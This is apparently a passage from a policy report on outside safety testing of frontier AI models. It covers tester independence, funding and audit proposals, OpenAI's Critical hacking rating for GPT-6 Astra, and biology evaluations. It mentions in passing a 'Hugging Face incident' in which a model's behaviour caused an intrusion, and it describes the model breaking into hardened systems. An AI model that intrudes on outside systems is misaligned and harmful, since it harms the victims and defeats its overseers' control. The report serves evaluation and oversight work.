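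When it considers disclosure appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release. OpenAI had the findings in time to act on them, but customers could use the model before they could read the report.

Testers and developers can agree to publish only some information about a test. In a piece that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous question sets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. SecureBio follows much the same policy.

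SecureBio also tries to stop developers from training models to pass its tests. It forbids them to train on its questions, reports only summary scores, and keeps some tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the shared ones have leaked.

The full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1. Judging by the published summary, SecureBio did well on model access, control of its methods and disclosure, and less well on time.

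This kind of review is limited because SecureBio is assessing its own work against a standard it helped to write. It is still useful because critics can check the specific promises in the standard. AEF-1 is less helpful for deciding how much access is enough. It requires enough access for the question being tested but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't say when a tester needs each kind of access.

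### The independence problem

Testers need a developer's continued cooperation to examine its unreleased models, so they have a reason to avoid upsetting the company even if it doesn't pay them.

Financial incentives can make the problem worse. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many testing organisations are small and could come to depend on a single client. Some of their staff may own shares they can't yet sell in a lab where they used to work, and others may hope to work at a lab later. Research on financial auditing has found that incentives like these push auditors towards conclusions that suit management.

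Contracts can make payment independent of the result, as SecureBio's do. This prevents the worst arrangement, in which a tester earns more for a reassuring report. But a tester who receives a fixed fee for each model can still lose the next fee by being difficult, so the terms of one contract can't remove the incentive to please the developer.

Income from sources other than labs helps more. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has won a contract from CAISI. It also belongs to a group that will develop biological tests for the European Commission over three years. SecureBio could probably survive losing a lab as a client, but it couldn't test that lab's unreleased models without permission. Grants also make testers dependent on their funders, because the field has so few.

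#### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the testers. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to $9.5 million to $50 million each, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

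A developer could no longer reward a friendly tester with more work, because the fund would choose the testers. Koivula and Tlaie also propose setting a limit on how long a tester can work with only one company before being replaced, and creating a protected way for testers to report interference.

The proposal deals with payment much better than with access. A company could pay its share and still give the chosen tester a weak version of the model and three days to examine it. The proposal calls for testers to have sufficient access, but the fund couldn't enforce this by itself. Having one main buyer is also risky, because a tester who fell out with the fund might lose all its paid work from developers at once. The fund would therefore need clear rules for choosing testers and a way to appeal. The proposal also calls for the labs' industry association to help set up the fund, which may make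 some critics doubt its independence from the start.

#### Full audits

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company. An auditor would test the company's models and examine how it protects them, uses them internally and makes safety decisions. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between the two would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

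The proposal has four levels of assurance, which are separate from the three access levels above. Brundage and colleagues regard the first as the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more private information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. The fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

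An audit could find problems that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as a warning that managers ignored. But an auditor paid by the company would still have a conflict of interest, and a routine audit could become a box-ticking exercise. Brundage and colleagues recognise both dangers, and want research into other ways to pay auditors and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board plays a similar role for financial auditors.

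These measures would take time, and the second assurance level is the most practical next step. It would help most if companies also promised minimum access, because even an independent auditor can't judge evidence that the company doesn't provide.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees willing to answer their questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information.

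Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more specific public explanation.

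The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce its confidentiality rules, even when the information goes to an invited evaluator. But the researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, outside evaluators may learn less from staff. Future contracts could reduce the uncertainty by stating which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share.

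### How OpenAI reached its Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in hacking even though inside and outside tests seemed to disagree. Irregular, the outside tester, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. When OpenAI's own experts tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it broke into both, taking less than 12 hours for the operating system.

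Any of several differences between the two sets of tests could explain the results. OpenAI gave Astra web access, a very high reasoning setting, up to 64 helper agents and the source code of the targets. OpenAI's experts supervised the work but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Irregular cut its tests off from the public internet. The targets were probably different too, and neither organisation published enough detail to compare how well protected they were.

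OpenAI was right to give its own successes more weight, because a model that can break into one hardened product still has that ability if it fails on another. Irregular's result is also useful, since it suggests the ability has limits.

The timing shows that the rating depended little on outside tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It was then still planning to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

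On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, citing benchmark results and its own tests on the browser and operating system. Irregular's results appeared in the system card two days later. They supported the view that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but someone with only Irregular's report could reasonably have chosen the lower rating.

OpenAI's evidence didn't match its threshold perfectly. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, and the first requires it to find and exploit new flaws in "many" hardened systems. Two successful expert tests are not many, though the model also found new flaws in other tests. OpenAI had to judge how far these results would extend to systems it hadn't tried. Since the higher rating brought stricter safeguards and a delay, this was a cautious way to handle the uncertainty. (A company can also benefit from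 announcing that its model is extremely capable, so the rating isn't purely an admission against its own interests.)

Because of the decision, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities when it first came out.

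Almost three months after Astra's release, AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. These results fit the second way of reaching the threshold better than the first, because the models had to plan and carry out a whole attack, while OpenAI's expert tests had focused on individual products. Despite the accidental head start, the rating is considerably more convincing with this support from a different kind of test than it was with OpenAI's tests alone.

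### Decisions about biology

In biology, the most important recent decisions have been that models fell short of a threshold, so they rest on low scores.

Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 with some uncertainty, and the model's system card has no separate section on outside biology testing that readers could compare with the company's own view.

A second opinion seems useful here because the threshold is about replacing experts, and no question set can show whether a model does that. Outside specialists could work with the model on long, harmless projects and report where they still had to correct it. SecureBio's specialists did something similar on a smaller scale with GPT-5.6 Sol.

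OpenAI's biology decision for GPT-6 Astra has more published outside evidence behind it, since SecureBio ran its own tests. One of them provides a simple check on OpenAI's figures. On the virology test, OpenAI reported a raw score of 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. If refused questions earned nothing in the raw score, the model refused about 7.3% of them, and leaving those out gives

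55.8 ÷ (100 − 7.3) ≈ 60.2%

SecureBio's score, calculated the same way, was 57.8%. The difference of 2.4 percentage points is small for a test with 322 questions, so the two results agree fairly well. This confirms that Astra knows a lot of virology. It does less to confirm that Astra is below the Critical level, because OpenAI based that judgement on four other tests that it ran itself.

### Can an outside finding stop a release?

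It is hard to find a public case in which an outside tester's finding delayed or stopped the release of a frontier model. Such a case could have gone unreported, because contracts are private and a developer that postpones a launch doesn't have to explain why or announce that it had set a date.

The delay to GPT-6 Astra is well documented, but it came from OpenAI's own tests. The Hugging Face incident is closer to an outside finding because Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but the company was the victim of the model's behaviour and had not been asked to do any testing. The two-week training pause that followed covered some of Astra's training, and OpenAI held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August.

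Outside findings have more clearly changed safeguards. For example, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one high-risk task, and OpenAI had time to fix the problem before release. But OpenAI released the model two working days after receiving the final report, which left very little time to deal with a serious problem found at the end.

Some changes appear only in the next model. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused too few high-risk biology requests. The refusal rate rose to 82.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell slightly, to 95.3%. OpenAI says it worked on areas where earlier models' refusals were weak, but doesn't say how much SecureBio's result influenced that work.

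Sometimes a release goes ahead before the outside tester can confirm the repair, as happened with UK AISI and GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards.

The developer makes the final decision. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no veto. Giving them one might be unwise, since a small organisation with a few days of access could make a mistake.

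A more modest improvement would be to agree in advance which results would delay a model's release. In a piece that AISI summarises, the French AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers who are short of time and money to consider first which decision their work could affect. A developer could write that decision into the contract, along with enough time to fix a fault and let the tester check the fix. If the developer then released the model without waiting, the tester could report this.
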